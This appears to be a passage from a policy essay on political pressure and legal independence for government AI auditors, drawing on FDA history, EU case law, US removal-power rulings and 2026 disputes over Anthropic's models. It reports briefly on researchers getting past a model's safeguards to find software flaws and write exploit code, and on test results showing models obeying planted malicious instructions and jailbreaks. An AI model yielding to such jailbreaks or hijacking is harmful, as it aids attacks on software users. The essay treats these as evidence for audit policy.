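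p < F/(F + M).

With F = 4 and M = 6, the threshold is 0.4. If a scandal at another company raises M to 36, the threshold falls to 4/40, or 0.1. A model with a 0.25 probability of being dangerous would have passed before the scandal but now fails, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

Political leaders can also move the threshold the other way. If they want the industry to grow quickly and they punish officials who get in its way, F might rise to 14 while M stays at 6. The threshold is then 0.7, and a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous will pass.

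The table applies these thresholds to 100 models whose probabilities of danger are spread evenly between 0 and 1, assuming the auditor's estimates are right on average.

| Situation | F | M | Threshold | Dangerous models passed | Safe models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 8 | 18 |
| After the scandal | 4 | 36 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Leaders punish false alarms | 14 | 6 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 4.5 |
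| Both costs rise sixfold | 24 | 36 | 0.4 | 8 | 18 |

In the last row, the auditor is under far more scrutiny than before the scandal but makes the same decision, because its decision depends on the ratio of the penalties it faces for the two kinds of mistake. Attention distorts a verdict when the public, the press or the government notices one kind of mistake much more than the other.

A careful auditor should lower its threshold for failing a system after a scandal if the scandal has shown that a certain failure does more harm than people had thought. The lower threshold is a distortion if missing a failure has become worse for the auditor but no worse for the public. Outsiders can't easily tell which has happened, particularly if the auditor publishes only "pass" or "fail". An auditor that reported a probability of 0.25 both before and after the scandal would at least show that its reading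 of the evidence hadn't changed.

Pressure could also affect the estimate itself, which the example holds fixed. A frightened auditor may keep testing until they find something alarming, and one whose superiors want good news may stop early.

### Drug approval after a scandal

In 2004 Merck withdrew its best-selling painkiller Vioxx over safety concerns, and the FDA was heavily criticised. *Pendulum swings toward more caution by FDA on drug decisions* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2007) reported that in recent months the agency had rejected many experimental drugs, or delayed them and asked for more data. The companies affected included GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Merck. This is consistent with a rise in M, but the FDA might also have received weaker applications that year.

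Better figures exist for drugs that were already on sale. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on an analysis of 522 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2012. After approval, these products accumulated 89 boxed warnings (prominent safety notices on the label) and 11 withdrawals. MDedge says the warnings "skyrocketed" after Vioxx, with 81% of the cases coming after 2004.

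That is less dramatic than it sounds, because many more of the 522 drugs were on the market by then. If approvals had been spread evenly over the 17 years, about 72% of the drugs' total time on sale up to the end of 2012 would have fallen after 2004, so roughly 72% of the warnings would be expected in those years even if nothing had changed at the FDA. The FDA also began new programmes to monitor drug safety around 2004, so it may simply have found more problems. The scandal probably helped bring about those programmes, which suggests that public attention can improve an auditor's evidence as well as change its judgement.

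Two of the FDA's enforcement divisions decided on warning letters to companies faster when press coverage of the agency's consumer protection work was more critical, and more slowly when it was more favourable. This held only in periods when the coverage was fairly intense. Nearly all the criticism was that the divisions enforced too little, so acting quickly was the obvious defence. The finding concerns the speed of the decisions, and the faster ones may still have been correct.

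### Drug approval under a deadline

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA had faced the opposite pressure, from critics who complained that it was too slow. Congress responded in 1992 with a law that introduced user fees to pay for more staff and set deadlines for the agency's reviews. The limit is six months for the most important drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that FDA decisions piled up just before the review deadlines, and that drugs approved at that point later had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that a looming deadline can cut short the work officials do in the last weeks of a review, when they decide what the label should say and how doctors should manage the risks. Some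 of the patient groups that had wanted faster approvals may have been worse off for them.

The study is observational. A drug with troubling data might take longer to review, putting its approval near the deadline, and also cause more trouble afterwards. Carpenter and his colleagues matched similar drugs to reduce this problem, but matching can only balance differences that researchers have recorded. The study is still the most useful of these for AI auditing, because it links a specific form of political control, one that didn't require telling reviewers to approve anything, to a later measure of whether their decisions were sound.

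Comparisons of drugs approved before and after the 1992 law give mixed results. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (*Health Affairs*, 2014) found new boxed warnings or withdrawals for 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 before it. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings and no support for the claim that faster reviews had made drugs less safe.

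Both comparisons measure the FDA's mistakes by its own warnings. If the agency became more willing to issue warnings after Vioxx, drugs from the 1990s and 2000s would look worse than older ones even if they were equally safe. Carpenter and his colleagues could reduce this bias by comparing drugs on either side of a deadline within the same years.

A government tester of AI models faces a similar deadline. Under Trump's June order it may get at most 30 days, and a developer with a launch date has good reason to hold it to that limit. If drug approval is a guide, it makes sense to look for problems in audits that finish just before the deadline, and in the parts that testers leave until the end, such as the wording of warnings.

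### Measuring how much the public cares

Researchers would need a good measure of salience to test any of this in AI. Stein and colleagues counted Google News results for each industry's risks between 2019 and 2024. They classed more than 15 million results as high salience and fewer than 5 million as low.

| Search term | Results (millions) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| online platforms | 49 | High |
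| cyber security nuclear plant | 43 | High |
| medical software | 20.7 | High |
| plane | 11.8 | Medium |
| AI foundation model | 6.5 | Medium |
| cybersecurity power grid | 0.05 | Low |

The wording of the searches is a likelier explanation for these results than differences in public concern. People are unlikely to care more about faulty medical software than about plane crashes, or 860 times as much about hackers at nuclear plants as about hackers in the power grid. One search term has "cyber security" as two words and another has it as one, and "AI foundation model" is a specialist's phrase that most news stories about AI would not use. Stein and colleagues rate the salience of AI as medium in their table but high in their text, where they conclude that this salience allows governments to build up oversight.

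Even a well-chosen search term would count what news outlets publish, which may differ from what readers worry about. A five-year total also doesn't show the jump after a scandal, which is what would change an auditor's threshold. Stein and colleagues admit that search data have pitfalls and cite a study that supports using them, but that study was about Google Trends, which tracks what people search for. Their ranking of industries by criticality doesn't depend on the news counts, so these problems affect only their inferences about salience.

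Opinion polls come closer, if pollsters ask the right question. Many people may say that AI worries them but vote on prices or healthcare, and politicians then have little reason to act on the worry. It would also help to know which mistake people fear. Someone who fears that the government will let a dangerous model through adds to M, and someone who fears that it will hold back a useful one adds to F, but both may say they are "concerned".

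A national average can also hide a difference between parties. If mainly one party's voters feared missed dangers, M would rise when that party took office and fall when it left, and the auditor could reach different verdicts on a model from the same evidence, depending on which party governed. If voters of both parties shared the fear, the auditor's incentives would be steadier, though it might then be too strict under both.

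## When the government has its own stake in an audited firm

Officials can want a particular audit result even when the public isn't watching, because the government has its own dealings with the firm. It may buy the firm's products, own shares in it, promote its industry abroad or be in open conflict with it. An auditor that takes no money from the firm it audits can still answer to a government with any of these interests.

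### Customer, investor, promoter, opponent

A government that depends on a product has a reason to want that product to pass its audit. If a ministry has built its systems around a model, a bad finding would force the ministry to replace the model or explain why it still uses it. A rule against auditors taking payment from the firms they audit doesn't apply, because the government is paying the firm.

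A government that buys AI models may also have its own idea of what is dangerous. Most safety testers want a model to refuse a harmful request, while an army may want to be sure that it obeys. An army's audit could therefore list as a defect a refusal that other testers would count as a safeguard. In a September 2026 ruling on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

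A government that owns shares in a developer gains when the firm's value rises, so it has a reason to audit that firm leniently and its competitors harshly. The gain goes to the treasury, not to the audit agency. Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A government that owned 10% of a firm that size would lose about $4.8 billion if an audit finding lowered the share price by 5%, which is more than 480 times the US testing centre's yearly budget.

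That example is hypothetical. In June 2026 a PBS News report by Sy and Hudgins described the US government as a customer of Anthropic and "potentially a future shareholder". The government did agree in August 2025 to take about a tenth of the chip maker Intel. A stake in a chip maker gives the government less reason to skew an audit of a model, because it ties the government's interests to the industry's growth rather than to one developer's test results.

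A government that promotes its national industry will want domestic firms to look good and foreign ones to look bad. Domestic firms bring it jobs, tax revenue and influence, and no rule about audit fees covers these benefits. Promoting national industry is part of the US testing centre's official purpose. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* calls the centre industry's "primary point of contact" within the government and a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

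Finally, a government may be hostile to a firm that has criticised it or refused its terms. Its bias is then towards harshness, and can arise without any payment. A government's interests in a firm can also conflict. In 2026 the US government was an aggrieved customer and open opponent of Anthropic while also promoting an industry in which Anthropic was a leader.

### The quarrel over military use

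The quarrel began with a Pentagon contract. Boak and O'Brien (2026) report in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Anthropic wanted an assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use it in any way it deemed lawful. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of defence work. No American company had been given that label before.

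The courts have disagreed about the motive. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked both measures and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as PPC Land reported. In August she struck down the designation. But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change its Claude models to stop them doing authorised work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

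Less than four months after its quarrel with Anthropic became public, the government had to judge the safety of Anthropic's models. The quarrel therefore bears on audits, even though none of it was an audit.

### The export controls of June 2026

Relations had improved in the meantime. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House chief of staff arranged to meet the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the general public.

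Amazon researchers soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June. The next evening Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

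*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a credible partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it, Anthropic had refused, and the export controls were a last resort. Officials reasoned that if researchers at an American company could get past the safeguards within days, a hostile state could too. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A person close to Anthropic said that the company had withdrawn this access without being threatened, and denied that it had refused to deal with the jailbreak.

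The warning deserves some weight because it came from Amazon, which had no obvious reason to want the models offline. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws and every model tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product, but dozens of outside specialists signed an open letter arguing that anyone could reproduce the results with other models, some of them freely downloadable, according to CyberScoop's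 *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, had read the research on the bypass and called the order "heavy handed". However, she got the research from Anthropic, and the government published little about what had alarmed it.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

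### A verdict without a published test

The testing centre did not issue the order, so the episode is evidence of how this government, not its testers, judges AI firms. The centre's role is unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named the centre.

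But Anthropic reported that the centre had praised its old safeguards as well as its new ones. If Kessler and Anthropic are both right, the department banned foreigners from using a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. The two accounts are compatible, since the testers may have looked at the old safeguards only after the order, and even very strong safeguards may be too weak for such a capable model. An assessment published with the order would have settled the matter.

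One test for a grudge is how the government treated a similar product from another firm. OpenAI's Daybreak could also find and repair software flaws, CyberScoop reported, but the order did not cover it. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and that Hegseth had celebrated the controls. That same month, however, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a similar request, the refusal could explain the harsher treatment without any grudge.

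A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated", but other remarks in the same article are harder to reconcile with a purely technical decision. People in or close to the administration complained that Anthropic communicated badly, didn't appreciate ideological differences and, after the shutdown, enlisted an expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". These complaints don't bear on whether a model is safe. Most of the sources are anonymous, but they were defending the order, so they had little reason to invent complaints that make it look personal.

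The letter fit its stated legal basis poorly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it relied on a rule about military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but covered nearly all foreigners and didn't explain which such uses the models made possible. In their 18 June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick who had evaluated the models, whether the department had held every developer's models to the same standard, and whether other unrestricted models had the same capability. The answers would help distinguish a safety judgement from a hostile one.

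The security worry was probably real, given what Mythos could do and who raised the alarm. Hostility to the firm may also have led officials to require less evidence, and the threshold formula p < F/(F + M) shows how it could. An official who dislikes a firm loses little by raising a false alarm about it, so F is small. If F falls from 4 to 1 while M stays at 6, the threshold drops from 0.4 to about 0.14. A model with a 25% chance of being dangerous would then fail, even though officials would pass the same model from a firm they didn't dislike. Owning shares in the firm would raise F and therefore the threshold.

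In the settlement, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the evaluators and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This could make the tests much better, but it also means that the company being audited supplies some of what its auditor needs, which a ban on fees would not prevent.

The government can now put pressure on developers too. Kessler told the committee that developers know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme for sharing models before release. This gives the testers less reason to keep developers happy, but it also makes companies less likely to dispute an unfairly harsh finding. Anthropic protested loudly in June, but Bove points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open hostility with the administration could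 hinder the sale.

### How the testing centre measured DeepSeek

The centre's reports on Chinese models are the best place to look for a promoter's bias in its work, because it has published them. On 30 September 2025 it released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It used 19 benchmarks to compare them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

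| What the centre measured | Main result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 |
| Cost of similar performance, on 13 benchmarks | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 |
| Hijacking of AI agents by malicious instructions | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey as American frontier models |
| Overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 responded to 94%, American models to 8% |
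| Inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many |
| Popularity | Downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% from January 2025 |

The security gaps are too wide for small changes in method to explain, and they matter to anyone who lets a model read email or run code. The weaknesses are mostly in the comparisons and headlines. For instance, NIST claimed in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones, but the figure beneath it is for a single American model, and the other three may have been more expensive.

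The choice of American models also matters for the security results. DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss are free to download, whereas people use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through their makers' services. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers needs to know how DeepSeek compares with gpt-oss, but the announcement gives only combined figures for the American models. The test of political narratives is reasonable for a Chinese model, but it covers only the Chinese government's propaganda, so an American model that repeated Washington's would not be penalised.

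Lutnick went well beyond the results when he said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre had tested only one foreign company's models, so its results can't support a conclusion about French or Canadian ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had also required the centre to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, so the decision to evaluate them publicly was political from the start.

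The choice of subject and the minister's summary therefore show a promoter's bias, but there is no sign that anyone changed a score. Outsiders can check the public benchmark scores by rerunning the tests, but they cannot check the private ones.

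## Legal protection from political instruction and dismissal

Legal protection for an auditor makes it harder for a government to get the audit result it wants. The usual protections are a fixed term for the agency's head, dismissal only for listed reasons ("for cause"), a ban on instructions, a separate budget and a duty to publish. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has most of them. The Supervisor may not seek or take instructions from anybody, has a separate heading in the EU budget and can lose the post early only on strictly limited grounds.

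Each device blocks one kind of pressure, and a determined government can usually find another.

| Device | Pressure it blocks | How a government can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Replacing the head when a new minister arrives | Abolish the office, or let the head hope for a second term |
| Dismissal only for cause | Threatening the head's job over a finding | Put pressure on staff who lack the same protection |
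| Ban on instructions | Ordering the agency to drop a test or reword a result | Make an informal request to someone whose promotion depends on it |
| Separate budget | A cut by the parent department after an unwelcome report | Persuade the legislature to make the cut |
| Duty to publish | Withholding a report | Classify it, or give the test to an agency without the duty |

### "Complete independence" in three European cases

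From the 1990s until 2018, an EU directive required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". The European Commission took three countries to court for not meeting this requirement.

German state governments could scrutinise the authorities that supervised private companies' use of data, and could influence, cancel or replace their decisions. Germany argued that the authorities needed independence only from the companies, and that state scrutiny was just the administration checking itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Commission v Germany* (2010). It pointed out that a state government may have contracts with a company, want to use the company's databases for tax or police work, or favour the company because the local economy depends on it. A government that buys AI models or promotes their makers has much the same conflicts of interest.

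The judges considered the risk of political influence enough on its own, without finding that any German government had misused its power. One reason was that the risk could lead to "prior compliance", in which an authority adjusts its decisions in advance to suit its superiors. Prior compliance is very hard to prove because nobody has to give an order.

Austria had better rules on paper. Its Data Protection Commission had six part-time members with five-year terms, and the law declared them free from instructions. The court held in *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012) that this was essential but not sufficient, and objected to three arrangements:

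- The member who managed daily business was a federal official, in practice always from the Federal Chancellery, whose superior supervised him and influenced his promotion.
- The commission's staff were also Chancellery officials under Chancellery supervision, although the commission was supposed to supervise the Chancellery.
- The Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about every aspect of the commission's work.

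Austria defended the right to information as a democratic link to parliament, but the court thought such a broad right exposed the commission to indirect influence. By this standard, the informal reporting to the White House that former US officials described in 2026 would be a defect even if the White House never asked for a change to a report. The court did not require a separate budget, so a ministry could hold the money as long as its control of staff and equipment did not compromise the commission's decisions.

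Hungary removed its data protection supervisor by abolishing his office. András Jóri had begun a six-year term in September 2008, but in January 2012 a new authority headed by Attila Péterfalvi took over his work, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Hungarian judgment (2014). In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the court accepted that a country may redesign its authority, but held that Hungary should have let Jóri finish his term because the new body had essentially the same tasks as the old one. Without such a rule, a government could remove an inconvenient supervisor by reorganising the office. The ruling came too late to help Jóri much, since his term would have ended less than six months later.

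Hungary also argued that if fear of early dismissal can make a supervisor compliant, so can hope of another term. The court did not address this argument, although Jóri's post was renewable once. A single long term removes the hope of reappointment, but a supervisor may still hope for some other public job afterwards.

The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, wrote much of this case law into statute. It sets a minimum term of four years and allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or when an official no longer meets the conditions for the job. It also requires a separate public budget, which the court had not required.

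### The American president's power to dismiss

American constitutional law has gone in nearly the opposite direction. Congress gave the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seven-year terms and allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the limit on dismissal was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected the FTC.

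Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution grants the executive power to a single president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and must act through subordinates. Voters can hold the president responsible for what those subordinates do only if the president can remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies for the United States, so he concluded that its members exercise the president's power and must be removable at will. Roberts added that officials whom Congress frees from the president's control often end up more subservient to Congress.

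Congress probably can't protect the members of any other commission with such powers either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Dozens of agencies have similar clauses. The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the court voted five to four to keep in place an injunction against Trump's removal of Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, Ballotpedia reported. The exception rests on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", and a new AI agency would have trouble claiming one.

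The court did not settle what happens to lower-ranking officials appointed by department heads, or to ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees, because it mentioned no exception for civil service protections. For an AI testing body, this question may matter more than the rule on commissioners, because the staff run the tests and write the first draft of the report.

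The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require Senate confirmation for more officials, a quorum before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote. On a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority would need someone from the minority. These rules would slow an agency down and could paralyse it. The Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on the procedures agencies must follow. A legal duty to publish test results by a certain date therefore looks safer than a clause protecting the agency's head from dismissal, though a president could dismiss a head who insisted on obeying that duty.

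A body that only measures and reports might still qualify for stronger protection, because the majority accepted that an office without executive power need not fall under the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, already works this way. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. For that reason, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that he could not be given executive powers. American law therefore seems to force a choice between an AI auditor that can stop a dangerous model and one that the president can't dismiss. It is doubtful that a tester inside the Commerce Department could qualify for protection from dismissal, since the majority named that department among those Congress could "commandeer" if Slaughter's argument succeeded.

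### The AI testing bodies

The US testing centre never had such protection. The Commerce Secretary could rename it, redirect it and change his mind about its head within days, because Congress had not set the head's term or the grounds for dismissal. In June, a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) provided for a study of whether the centre should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, and what further powers and money it should have. Becoming an agency might have given the centre a firmer legal basis, but would have left it under the same Secretary.

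The UK AI Security Institute has no statute of its own either. In February 2025, ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and narrowed its focus without legislation. Its civil servants have some protection from the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which requires selection on merit and a code of conduct that includes objectivity and impartiality. The Act makes it difficult for a minister to fill the institute with party loyalists, but it doesn't stop the minister from choosing which risks the institute studies or holding back a report. The department also promotes the British AI industry, so the institute would fail the test that the European judges applied to Austria.

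The EU AI Office would probably fail this test too. It has no legal personality separate from the Commission, and its director is a Commission official with superiors. The EU treaties protect the Commission from instructions by national governments, so a French minister could not lawfully order the Office to go easy on a French developer. But they do not protect the Office from the Commission's own leaders, who want a strong European AI industry. The Office must also promote AI as well as supervise it. A scientific panel of independent experts, set up under the AI Act, provides a partial check because it can formally alert the Office to dangerous models.

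National authorities under the AI Act supervise most other AI systems. Article 70 requires them to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but it omits the word "complete", sets no minimum term of office and does not explicitly ban instructions. A government could therefore argue that an agency under a minister qualifies. The Act is stricter for high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, where the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. EU lawmakers evidently thought strong independence was most needed where the state itself uses the AI.

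### Independence in the American bills of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate advanced AI that were before Congress in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before any advanced model is released.

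A regulator that can block a product enforces the law against private parties, which the Supreme Court counts as executive power. A clause protecting the regulator's head from dismissal would therefore probably fail in court, whichever of these bills contained it. Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would also place it beside the officials who promote American AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the developers, which should give the evaluators better access but would also mean they work alongside the people they assess.

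The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, defines the regulator as an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the president nominates all the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. It attributes the difference to a quirk of naming. An earlier draft gave most of the job to the director of the US testing centre, whom the Secretary would also have appointed. That draft would have given the centre a basis in law, but the July text did not mention the centre.

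The power to appoint an official includes the power to dismiss them unless a statute provides otherwise. The Secretary who imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June could therefore have dismissed the Under Secretary over an unwelcome finding. The bill would also have let the Secretary issue emergency orders against developers over imminent catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The July text left out Senate confirmation, a safeguard Congress can still require after *Slaughter*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows that the bill had sponsors from both parties and was pending in House committees.

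The July text contains far more detail about private auditors. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a licence, the organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It sends its assessments to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to have a finding softened before the government sees it.

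The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Auditors there filed false reports even though the regulator could strike them off. Licensing helps only if the Under Secretary withdraws licences from lenient auditors.

Nearly all of these safeguards protect auditors from industry rather than from the government. The Under Secretary writes the licensing rules and must revoke a licence after finding, for example, that new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete. If the White House disliked an auditor's reports, the Under Secretary could make that finding honestly or as a pretext. Public consultation on the rules and expert panels to advise on licences would provide some protection. The GAO would also report every year on the auditors' independence, but only from the AI industry.

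Two of the bill's definitions could also affect findings. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so auditors would not have to consider some of the ways the government might use a model. The bill also treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An Under Secretary who values growth highly could accept a great deal of danger under that test without misstating any evidence. The public would learn little about this from the Under Secretary's yearly report, which is to contain only anonymised and aggregated information about safety incidents.

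### Protection on paper and in practice

Political scientists measure formal independence by reading statutes. Fabrizio Gilardi's index, introduced in 2002 in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies*, covers five areas: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Each provision receives a score from 0 to 1. An agency gets 0 on dismissal, for instance, if whoever appoints its head can remove them at will. The index is the average of the scores for the five areas.

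Averaging can hide a serious weakness. An agency that scores 1 in four areas and 0 for its head averages 0.8, the same as an agency that scores 0.8 in all five, though a minister could control the first by replacing its head. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, addressed part of the problem with a statistical model that uses legal provisions to estimate an agency's underlying independence. The model also estimates how informative each provision is, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that all count equally. It still measures only the text of the law. On paper, for example, Austria's commission had fixed terms and a ban on instructions, while the Chancellery supervised its staff.

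Studies disagree about how well formal independence predicts independence in practice. *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Maggetti 2007) compared European regulators and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop 2013) found that it did make a difference, judging by the turnover of agency heads. Turnover is an imperfect measure, though, because a head who always does what ministers want will also keep the job. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik 2015) studied several hundred appointments in Western Europe and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get top posts at agencies with greater formal independence. This suggests that some governments appoint allies to run agencies they can't give orders to.

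None of these studies checked whether protected agencies' findings were more accurate, as the backchecks in Gujarat did for private auditors. Legal protection reduces a known incentive to please politicians, and there is some evidence that it affects who keeps office, but its effect on the accuracy of AI audits is unknown.

### Who controls a protected agency

Germany objected that voters have no control over an authority that ministers cannot instruct. It argued that democracy requires officials to follow the instructions of a government that answers to parliament, especially when those officials can intervene against citizens and companies. *The Independence Illusion*, published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, makes a similar point about judges. They are as independent as anybody, but somebody must still be able to stop a judge from sleeping through closing arguments.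 Germany's scrutiny of the authorities was meant to check that their work was rational, lawful and proportionate, and SCL thinks a democracy needs such checks.

The European judges replied that independence from ministers does not remove democratic control. Parliament or the government can appoint the authority's leaders, parliament can define its powers and require regular reports, and courts can review its decisions. These controls work well against unlawful conduct but less well against poor judgement, because a court will seldom overrule a tester on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a parliament may not notice the problem for years.

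Drift towards industry is most likely when few outsiders are watching, and it is harder to deal with because it need not involve misconduct. If a protected head gradually adopted the developers' view of which risks are serious, a minister who noticed could not dismiss the head for it. The rule that protects an honest auditor from a hostile minister would therefore also protect a captured one. A fixed term at least limits how long this can last, and a change of leadership gives parliament an opportunity to ask what the agency has been approving.

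Published reasons would help catch both problems earlier. If an agency publishes its tests, its thresholds and its reasons for passing a model, outside researchers can point out a lenient standard, and a court or parliamentary committee can examine the agency's reasoning. When the details are too dangerous to release, a few legislators or judges with security clearance could read the full report. If the agency kept its reasons secret from them too, they would have to take its decisions on trust, however well the law protected its head.

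## Bribes, gifts and officials' financial interests

Protecting a tester from ministers does not stop it from taking money from a developer. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) set out economists' standard approach to this problem, which has three parties: a principal (here, the government), a supervisor (its tester) and an agent (the developer). The government can't see how dangerous an AI model is, so it depends on what the tester chooses to tell it.

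### A tester with two paymasters

Tirole gives the example of a factory where a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer checks a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only that the parts have arrived. If the owner can observe every payment, an honest report is easy to get. The engineer receives the same salary whatever the report contains, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and the owner can cut the worker's pay when the engineer finds many faults.

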